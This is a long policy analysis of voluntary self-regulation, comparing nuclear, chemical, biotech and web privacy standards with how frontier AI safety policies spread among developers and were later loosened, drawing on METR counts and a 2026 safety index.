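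Certification made little measurable difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes at members' facilities with changes elsewhere. They found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they count against the view that the programme's main weakness was a lack of outside checks.

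One explanation is that although an auditor makes a breach more likely to be noticed, this adds little to the penalty S if the company loses almost nothing when it is caught. The auditors also checked management systems rather than emissions, and by then the law already required most of the programme's content, so a certificate could add less.

### A pause and a screening rule in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape from the laboratory and cause disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

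Nobody could force researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the group agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

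The pause required much less than a long halt to AI development would. It lasted about seven months, until the meeting, and covered a narrow set of experiments in a fairly small number of laboratories, whose members mostly knew each other. A biologist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results without admitting it. Biologists who waited risked losing scientific fame, but hardly any commercial money yet. Genentech, the first well-known company to build a business on the technique, was founded in 1976.

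In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines for every institution it funded. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. In 1981 the NIH took funding away from Martin Cline, a Californian researcher who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval. The NIH could not enforce the guidelines on private companies, though many promised to follow them. Over the following years, it relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared, which made complying easier.

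Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, are a harder case because those that take precautions compete for customers with those that don't. In 2009, several companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to prevent customers from obtaining genetic material for biological weapons. Its members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They estimate that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

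Members pay for this themselves. The software is cheap to run, but specialists have to examine suspicious matches, most of which turn out to be harmless, and customers may have to wait. Screening also adds proportionally more to the price as DNA gets cheaper. A hypothetical average cost of $5 per order would add 1 percent to a $500 order but 10 percent to a $50 one. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster, and honest customers get nothing extra for paying more.

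Even with 80 percent of the market covered, protection also depends heavily on the companies that have not joined, because someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that will sell it. A safeguard against the misuse of AI models has the same weakness if one capable model lacks it.

Governments have tried to give companies a financial reason to screen. The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. The requirement would have given those companies an advantage without directly regulating their competitors. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so companies could not be sure that the demand would come.

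### How frontier AI compares

The nuclear and chemical programmes both began with companies that were worried about their industry's reputation. The two programmes differed in most other ways, and AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some of these ways and the chemical companies in others.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2002 | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
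| Few firms | 27 members in 2007, and no operator outside | About 180 members, and many companies outside | Few, but in rival countries |
| Shared fate | Strong | Strong for accidents, weak for routine pollution | Partial |
| Real inspection | Every two years, with peers on the team | Companies assessed themselves | Companies mostly assess themselves |
| Private candour | Confidential reports, with ratings shown to other chief executives | Private reports to the association | Limited by trade secrets |
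| Penalty | Embarrassment, pressure on boards, insurance | Expulsion, never used | No common penalty |
| Regulator behind it | Could close a plant | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Weak |

An AI accident could harm the whole industry. Trout argues that each developer may invest too little in safety partly because an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage developers' collective reputation. But a developer may also gain when a rival has an accident. Suppose the accident costs each of the other developers 3 in lost trust and new rules, but brings each of them 2 in customers who leave the company responsible. Each loses 1 overall, whereas a utility with a local monopoly would lose the full 3, so a developer has only a third as much reason to pay for inspections that would prevent the accident. If the customers it gained were worth 4, it would have no commercial reason to pay for those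 inspections.

Barkett and colleagues observe that the knowledge needed to evaluate frontier models comes from building them. The best inspectors therefore probably already work for a developer, which is a strong argument for peer inspection. But utilities bought their reactors from a few manufacturers and had little to hide from each other, whereas an AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable assets. An engineer who spent five weeks examining those methods would find it hard to forget them after returning to a competitor. Developers can test one another's finished models without revealing so much, and outside evaluators with permanent access could see more without working for a rival.

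Peers may also be too forgiving. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of good relations had taken the place of checking. In a new technology, common practice also becomes the measure of what is acceptable. INPO inspectors could recognise a badly run plant because they had seen well-run ones. If every AI developer skips the same test, an inspector from one may see nothing wrong at another.

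The nuclear timetable is unworkable for AI because a developer's models change far more in two years than a reactor does. Developers racing one another would resist the delay of a separate five-week inspection for each model. It would be more practical for inspectors to stay in the company and examine how it makes decisions, with shorter checks before each release. This arrangement would suit a standard for procedures better than one for model design.

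Confidentiality is harder to justify for AI than it was for nuclear power. INPO can promise its members privacy partly because it must ensure that the NRC learns of any defect they are legally required to report. Without such a duty, AI developers who inspected each other in private might all know about a danger that nobody outside had heard of. Barkett and colleagues recommend an independent investigator that publishes its findings in full and an anonymous reporting system that doesn't punish people for admitting mistakes. Aviation has both, which suggests that staff can be candid even when some findings are made public.

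The largest difference is what happens after a bad inspection. Barkett and colleagues write that AI developers define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, which is close to how Responsible Care worked before 2002. Outside inspectors would reveal more about which developers follow their policies. But the chemical industry added them in 2005 and saw no measurable improvement. At Peach Bottom, years of private warnings achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. Developers that want inspections to change behaviour would therefore need to agree in advance on a penalty for failing one, and give someone other than the company's competitors the power to impose it.

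## Voluntary standards that were ignored

A voluntary standard can fail even when it is simple, finished and built into software that almost everyone uses. If a company loses money by following it and nothing happens to companies that don't, V(n) and S(n) are both zero. The adoption condition becomes P ≥ C, so the company follows the standard only if doing so pays by itself. Two privacy standards for the web failed this way, and robots.txt, which had worked for decades, weakened when the business around it changed.

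### Do Not Track

Advertising companies track people across websites, mostly with cookies, which are small files stored in the visitor's browser. Do Not Track (DNT) was meant to let people refuse this with a single setting. When it is on, the browser adds "DNT: 1" to each request it sends. "DNT: 0" means the user allows tracking, and if the user has made no choice, the browser sends neither. The signal doesn't block anything, so it works only if the company that receives it decides to stop tracking.

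Privacy groups proposed a national Do Not Track list in 2007, but browser makers took up the idea seriously only after December 2010, when staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) backed a single opt-out for tracking. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added a Do Not Track signal to their browsers within months, and Google followed in late 2012. Adding the signal cost browser makers little, while advertising companies, news sites and other publishers that depend on advertising would bear most of the cost.

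The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group to agree on what the signal meant. The group first met in September 2011 and was supposed to finish by July 2012. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, interviewed participants and counted 105 teleconferences by March 2014, typically ninety minutes long, and seven meetings that lasted several days. The group still had not agreed on a definition of "tracking".

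Its members also disagreed about facts. A Yahoo representative argued that a company could make data anonymous by scrambling the code that identified each person. Researchers from Princeton and Stanford replied that the data remained personal if someone could still link it to that person. Nobody had the authority to settle such questions. The chairs could not impose a text, and participants didn't know whose agreement counted as consensus.

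Delay suited the advertising companies, which could keep tracking people until there was an agreement. One privacy advocate told Tene and Hughes that the industry would benefit most if the talks produced nothing. Tene and Hughes think this overstates how united the industry was, since some companies worried more that rivals would use the standard against them. But they agree that companies lost nothing by stalling, because they didn't face regulation if the talks failed.

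The advertisers had once seemed willing to compromise. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main advertising associations, said it had agreed at a White House event in February 2012 that its members would honour the signal as long as browsers did not turn it on by default. On 31 May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn it on by default. An executive said Microsoft wanted to offer an experience that was "private by default", eWeek reported.

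An invented example shows why the default mattered so much. Suppose an advertising company earns $10 a year from each user it tracks and $5 from each user it doesn't. If 5 of its 100 users send the signal, honouring it costs $25 out of $1,000, or 2.5 percent of revenue. If 50 users send it because their browser does so by default, the cost is 25 percent. Few people change a default setting, and all versions of Internet Explorer together had more than half the desktop market. Every participant Tene and Hughes interviewed called Microsoft's decision a cataclysm for the talks.

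In October 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance announced in its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* that companies did not have to honour a Do Not Track signal set by a browser maker, and that the bodies policing the alliance's rules would not penalise anyone for ignoring one. The alliance argued that such a signal expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's. This position suited advertisers, but W3C's engineers accepted the same principle. Their final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), requires browsers to leave the setting off until the user makes a deliberate choice.

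In July 2013 the working group rejected the alliance's proposal for a narrower version of Do Not Track. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), it would have limited how companies kept the addresses of pages a person had visited, but let them continue collecting presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". The alliance left in September. Mastria (2013), who wrote its letter of withdrawal, no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution.

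The group continued without it and eventually defined tracking, roughly, as collecting data about a person's activity across sites that different parties control, and using or sharing that data outside the site it came from. But the specification for the signal placed no duties on companies that received it. A separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), listed practices that a company could claim to follow. All the major browsers could send the signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) wrote in announcing the decision.

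Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from its Safari browser the next month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that an unusual combination of browser settings can help a tracker recognise someone. Asking not to be tracked could therefore make a person slightly easier to track.

Honouring the Do Not Track signal cost advertisers money however "tracking" was defined, and they lost nothing by ignoring it. Microsoft's decision to turn the signal on by default gave them a reason to abandon it, but probably didn't decide the outcome, because the industry as a whole still did not honour the signal after Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The years of argument about definitions don't explain the failure either, since having a definition did not lead to adoption.

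### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, works almost identically to Do Not Track. The browser adds a "1" to its requests to ask the website not to sell or share the user's personal information. The main difference is that California's privacy law gives residents the right to opt out of such sales and requires businesses to treat a signal like this as a valid request. The law therefore also defines what the recipient must do, which the W3C group had debated for years.

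California has enforced Global Privacy Control. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state's attorney general accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and of ignoring opt-outs sent through the signal. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million to the state's privacy agency in a case that also involved ignored opt-out signals. These cases show that some companies disregarded even a binding signal, but not how many others complied. Still, they gave companies' lawyers a reason to check their websites, which Do Not Track never did.

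Websites had to recognise the signal before browsers had to offer it, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) points out. Californians whose browser lacked the feature had to install an extension or opt out site by site. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that closes this gap from 1 January 2027. It requires every browser to include an opt-out setting that a reasonable person can easily find, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Users still have to turn the setting on, so the law avoids the dispute over Microsoft's default. A browser maker that complies is not liable for websites that ignore the signal, as Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom Signs Browser Opt-Out Signal Bill* notes.

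Global Privacy Control places fewer limits on sites than Do Not Track did, since a site may still collect data for its own use. That makes it easier to honour, so the law may not fully explain the difference. IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0* had suggested that advertisers might start to respect users' preferences if regulators enforced them or if more people blocked trackers. Either change would make ignoring those preferences more expensive.

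### Privacy policies that nobody read, in a language for machines

The W3C published an earlier standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), in 2002. A website would describe its privacy practices in code, and the browser would compare them with what the user was willing to accept. Sites could also send each cookie with a compact policy made of short codes, such as TEL for telemarketing or FIN for financial information.

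Unlike Do Not Track, P3P came with a penalty for sites that did not adopt it. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 rejected cookies from advertisers and other third parties if the cookies had no compact policy, or if the policy stated that personal information was used without offering the user a choice. Many sites therefore adopted compact policies so that the browser would accept their cookies.

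*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) used software to check the compact P3P policies of 33,139 websites for invalid, missing and contradictory codes, and found errors at 11,176 of them, about a third. Most of the sites came from a P3P search engine's records, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole web. Only 21 percent of the sites had the full P3P policy that the standard required alongside the compact one.

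Some errors were probably typing mistakes, but others were hard to explain that way. Amazon's policy consisted of the single invalid code AMZN. Facebook's had consisted of the word HONK, and a year later it contained only two codes, which dealt with how to resolve privacy disputes and gave no information about the data Facebook collected.

Internet Explorer accepted all of these. It looked for unacceptable combinations of codes, skipped any codes it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing. As a result, 98 percent of the invalid policies left cookies unblocked. A site that truthfully disclosed objectionable practices could have its cookies blocked, while one that sent nonsense kept them. The chance d of being noticed, introduced earlier for gatekeepers, was close to one for a site with no policy and close to zero for a site with a false one. Chrome, by contrast,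 could check directly whether a site used HTTPS.

Web developers soon shared the trick. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid three-code policy to developers whose cookies were being blocked, and Leon and colleagues found it at 2,756 sites. A blog post offered a longer policy, with no detectable errors, that would get a cookie past any privacy setting. This policy appeared at 4,360 sites. The researchers checked 30 of them by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the policies they found properly matched the codes.

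Certification by an outside company did not help much. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had approved 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies contained errors. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had not acted against anyone for a false one. Leon and colleagues expected errors to fall if Internet Explorer rejected faulty policies, although sites might then write false ones that were harder to detect.

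### robots.txt and the end of a bargain

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or crawlers, may visit which pages. The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still read the pages.

Search engines obeyed robots.txt for decades because the arrangement gave them pages to list and brought websites visitors. They also lost little by obeying, because most sites wanted to be found. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises an earlier study of more than 7,500 websites, which found that sites were more likely to let in popular search engines' crawlers. A search engine that ignored the file would have gained some pages of little interest to searchers and angered the sites it depended on.

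AI developers changed this bargain in two ways. They collected web pages as training data, which sends no visitors back. Then search engines and chatbots began to answer questions from pages they had just retrieved. In March 2025 Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits with a summary. *terms.txt* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that Pew did not claim the summaries caused the difference, and the questions that bring up a summary may differ from those that don't.

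Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text that websites placed off limits to AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5 percent in large collections of web pages, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. This included some of the most useful text, so a developer that obeyed robots.txt while its rivals ignored it would train on worse data.

Estimates of how often AI crawlers ignore robots.txt vary. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested bots against increasingly strict versions of the file. Under a complete ban, a compliant bot should fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers scored each bot by the share of its visits that went to that file. A bot that read the file once and then fetched nine other pages would score 0.1. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a ban on all pages.

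AI assistants and AI search crawlers did better than the researchers expected, and almost as well as the crawlers of companies that help websites rank higher in search results. But behaviour varied widely between bots, and operators' public promises did not reliably predict it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring the file rose from about 3 percent at the end of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from publishers' alarm, and any scraper can give a false name, so other scrapers may be responsible for some of the violations recorded against well-known developers.

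Developers also disagree with publishers about which programs robots.txt covers. OpenAI, for example, uses one crawler to collect training data, another for its search index, and a third program to open pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them. It says the first two follow robots.txt, but the rules may not apply to the third because a person started the request. Google and Perplexity take a similar position on programs that act for a user. Anthropic says all its bots follow the file, including the one that fetches pages for Claude's users.

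The argument for exempting AI assistants that fetch pages for users is reasonable up to a point, since a person with an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt before opening a page. But for the publisher, an assistant's visit is much closer to a crawler's than to a reader's. A reader sees the page's advertisements and may subscribe, while an assistant can summarize ten pages for its user in one paragraph.

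Publishers have few good options within robots.txt itself. *terms.txt* describes the file as a statement of preference that people now expect to function as a licence. It cites Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, as saying that a small site must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, instead of relying on the crawlers to obey robots.txt.

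### Four ways an AI safety standard could fail

A dispute over what a term means is most dangerous when one side benefits from delay. Developers could support a rule requiring outside tests for "significantly more capable" models, then argue for years about which models qualify while they release them. Tene and Hughes recommend that talks on standards start from a draft text, give the chair the power to record decisions, and take place under the threat of formal regulation to discourage stalling.

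Another problem with Do Not Track was that browser makers could announce the standard while advertisers bore the cost. Similarly, researchers, cloud companies and AI customers could agree on a safety standard that looks widely supported, even though none of them would have to delay a model. Such support means little unless it includes the companies that would lose money by complying.

P3P shows the danger of leaving false claims unchecked. If a cloud company or an app store required a safety certificate but never examined it, developers would have good reason to get the cheapest one. The number of certified models could then rise without any change in how developers tested them. A gatekeeper that can't verify a claim may do better to require something narrower that it can verify, such as access for an outside tester.

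Finally, robots.txt shows that companies may follow a voluntary standard for years because each side benefits, then stop when the benefits end. AI developers have gained trust, staff and some protection from regulation by making safety commitments, and several have weakened those commitments as competition grew. If developers have followed a standard only while it was easy, their record does not show whether they would still follow it when safety meant losing a lead.

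Web users and publishers could themselves block trackers and crawlers that ignored their requests. People whom an unsafe AI model might harm usually can't block it, because the developer or an attacker runs it on machines those people don't control.

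## How frontier safety policies spread, and what companies kept

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing its models for severe risks and adding safeguards as the models became more dangerous. Eighteen months later twelve companies had such plans, known as frontier safety policies, although no law then required them. This is the clearest case so far of AI developers copying a safety practice from a competitor. But several of these companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten the parts that could have hurt their business most.

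The idea of frontier safety policies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three companies' policies and found that they shared the same main elements.

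### From threshold to test to safeguard

A policy starts from the ways a model could contribute to a disaster. The most common are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. For each, the developer describes a capability that would make the danger serious, called a capability threshold. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

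The developer then tests whether its model is near the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily make a model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may seem harmless until someone finds a way around the refusals. The leading developers therefore also test versions that don't refuse.

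A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect its parameters from theft, since a thief could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can do with it, for example by blocking certain questions. Under the stricter policies, a developer whose safeguards aren't ready must hold back the model or stop developing it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the weapons threshold, and released it with the stronger safeguards.

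The safety cost C is highest at the last step in this sequence, a halt, because only a halt could make a company fall behind its competitors. A developer can therefore adopt a policy while C is low and find out years later how high it can get.

### Sixteen signatures and a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish such policies. They included the main American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave them until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It contains no penalty for missing that deadline. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not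 develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

About a month after the Paris summit, nine of the sixteen original signatories had a finished policy and xAI had a draft, according to the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a document on AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other four, Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, as having published nothing. Of the four companies that joined the commitments after Seoul, Nvidia and the start-up Magic published policies, while the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not. That brought the total to twelve, counting xAI's draft.

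The number of policies was still twelve in METR's December 2025 edition, the latest count. The table shows how many of them contained each element METR looked for.

| Element of the policy | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows it | 10 | 12 |
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 11 | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters | 11 | 11 |
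| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |

All twelve companies said how they would change their policies, but only eight said when they would stop developing a model. Three set no capability thresholds, which makes it hard to say what a test result should trigger. METR records whether a policy contains an element, not how strict it is, so a company could weaken its promise to halt without changing METR's count.

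### How much the policies differ

Companies that promise to prevent catastrophe can mean very different things by it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's policy covers attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be large enough for xAI's definition but probably not for OpenAI's.

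Companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model adds to a risk. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. That baseline stays fixed as other companies' models improve. In its 2025 policy, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a Meta model would not cross that threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help. If all developers used Meta's test, then once one of them released a model with a dangerous capability, the others could release models with the same capability without crossing the threshold.

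The lists of dangers have not converged either. During 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, as well as radiological and nuclear weapons, from the categories its policy tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wrote mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Some variety is reasonable, since Cohere's models may never come close to helping anyone build a weapon. But because the policies share an outline and not a specification, an outsider can't use them to compare companies the way a buyer can compare two certified smoke alarms.

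### Why companies copied the policy

The summit deadline probably had the largest effect on the number of policies. Three of the sixteen original signatories had a policy when they signed in Seoul. Seven more published one by March 2025, counting xAI's draft, and the other six published none during the rest of that year. If companies had mainly been responding to customers or to their own worries about risk, their policies would probably have appeared more evenly over time. The deadline worked on most signatories even though it had no formal penalty, perhaps because publishing a policy took little effort and journalists would easily have noticed a missing one.

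OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months, before the Seoul summit, so a deadline can't explain its timing. People often move between these companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the idea would have spread easily, though this is a guess based on how small the field is. METR's role is better documented. It developed the concept and, according to its *Published company policies*, has written sample policies and offers to advise developers on writing theirs. A company that can start from a template needs less time to write a policy.

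Expected legal requirements have mattered more since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that five developers published or updated fuller policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This helps explain the recent revisions but explains much less about the early ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the process a "race to the top" and gives most weight to reputation, especially among recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's hires chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic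 publishes, and detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry.

In the adoption condition, a lost recruit is part of S(n), the penalty for staying out. No government has to impose this penalty, and it could be large, because a few researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company. But it has limits. Suppose twenty researchers, each worth $5 million to a company, refuse to work there unless it has a safety policy. The company would gain by spending up to $100 million on a policy and a team to carry it out, but not by delaying a model for six months if the delay cost it $1 billion. Recruits can also see whether a policy exists much more easily than whether its thresholds are strict. Competition for recruits is therefore likely to spread practices that are visible and fairly cheap.

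Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, because it then has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. This is one executive's account of his own company, and the benefit he claims is hard to measure because nobody knows what rivals would have done without Anthropic.

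The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects on his blog thezvi that Anthropic encourages rivals not only to copy its safety practices but also to build superhuman AI sooner. He believes the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, so the safety benefit doesn't justify the speedup. He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to lead, because Amodei says a company that is behind can still influence rivals' safety practices, though less strongly. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. However, he thinks the effects of this are usually good.

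Their disagreement depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is. Amodei thinks that careful work can make the risks very small, in which case spreading it is worth speeding up development somewhat. If even the most careful developer doesn't know how to control a much more capable model, building one sooner with better procedures helps little. In some of the race models described earlier, adding another close competitor makes every team less safe. But those models don't allow one team's good example to change what the others do, which Amodei says happens.

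### How far companies kept their promises

In 2023, before Seoul, fifteen companies signed a broader set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

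The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months earlier. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing doesn't explain all of that group's high score, because part of it reflects which companies were asked to sign.

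The lowest average, 17 percent, was for protecting the parameters of unreleased models, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and no company met more than two of the three indicators.) Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their parameters and good security reasons not to describe how, so the low average probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. The next-lowest average, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse because such a programme works only if people know about it.

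The companies' scores on individual indicators follow their own interests fairly closely. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which is information they also use to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for all the dangers named in the commitments. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that made no such models received full marks. A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing anything about it. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives competitors little reason to keep their own.

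The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, published more recent evidence on frontier developers in July 2026, in the fourth edition of its index. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, partly through a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

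| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety policy | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Signed, policy published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Signed, policy published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Signed, policy published |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Signed, policy published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Signed, no policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Signed, policy published |
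| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed, no policy |

Mistral and Z.ai still had no policy two years after signing. xAI published one but has a lower overall score than two companies that didn't. Its policy contains numerical thresholds, which most of the others lack, but the reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and they called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

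The reviewers also found weaknesses at companies near the top of the ranking. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, so they could not have warned against that use.

One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's supporters. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some safeguards that the reviewers look for make little sense for open-weight models like Mistral's. But Mistral has also not published the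 policy it promised in Seoul, and its use of open weights doesn't explain that.

### The promises that companies loosened

In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. A new clause allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards can prevent much less harm once such a system is available. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

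Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 90 percent of misuse attempts, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 20 percent. Anyone OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own requirement to 30 percent would do little additional harm. This may be correct for a single decision. But if every developer has the same clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

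A conditional promise can sustain a standard, as it does in the repeated game described earlier. But that game starts with everyone following the standard. Several capable AI developers have never published a safety policy, so the conditions for relaxing safeguards could arise without anyone breaking a promise.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Anthropic no longer promises this if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It instead publishes a roadmap of the safeguards it aims to build and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of these reports.

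Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Developers reason this way when following a standard almost alone is too great a burden. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to accept that burden, but withdrew the promise when it seemed more likely to have to bear it.

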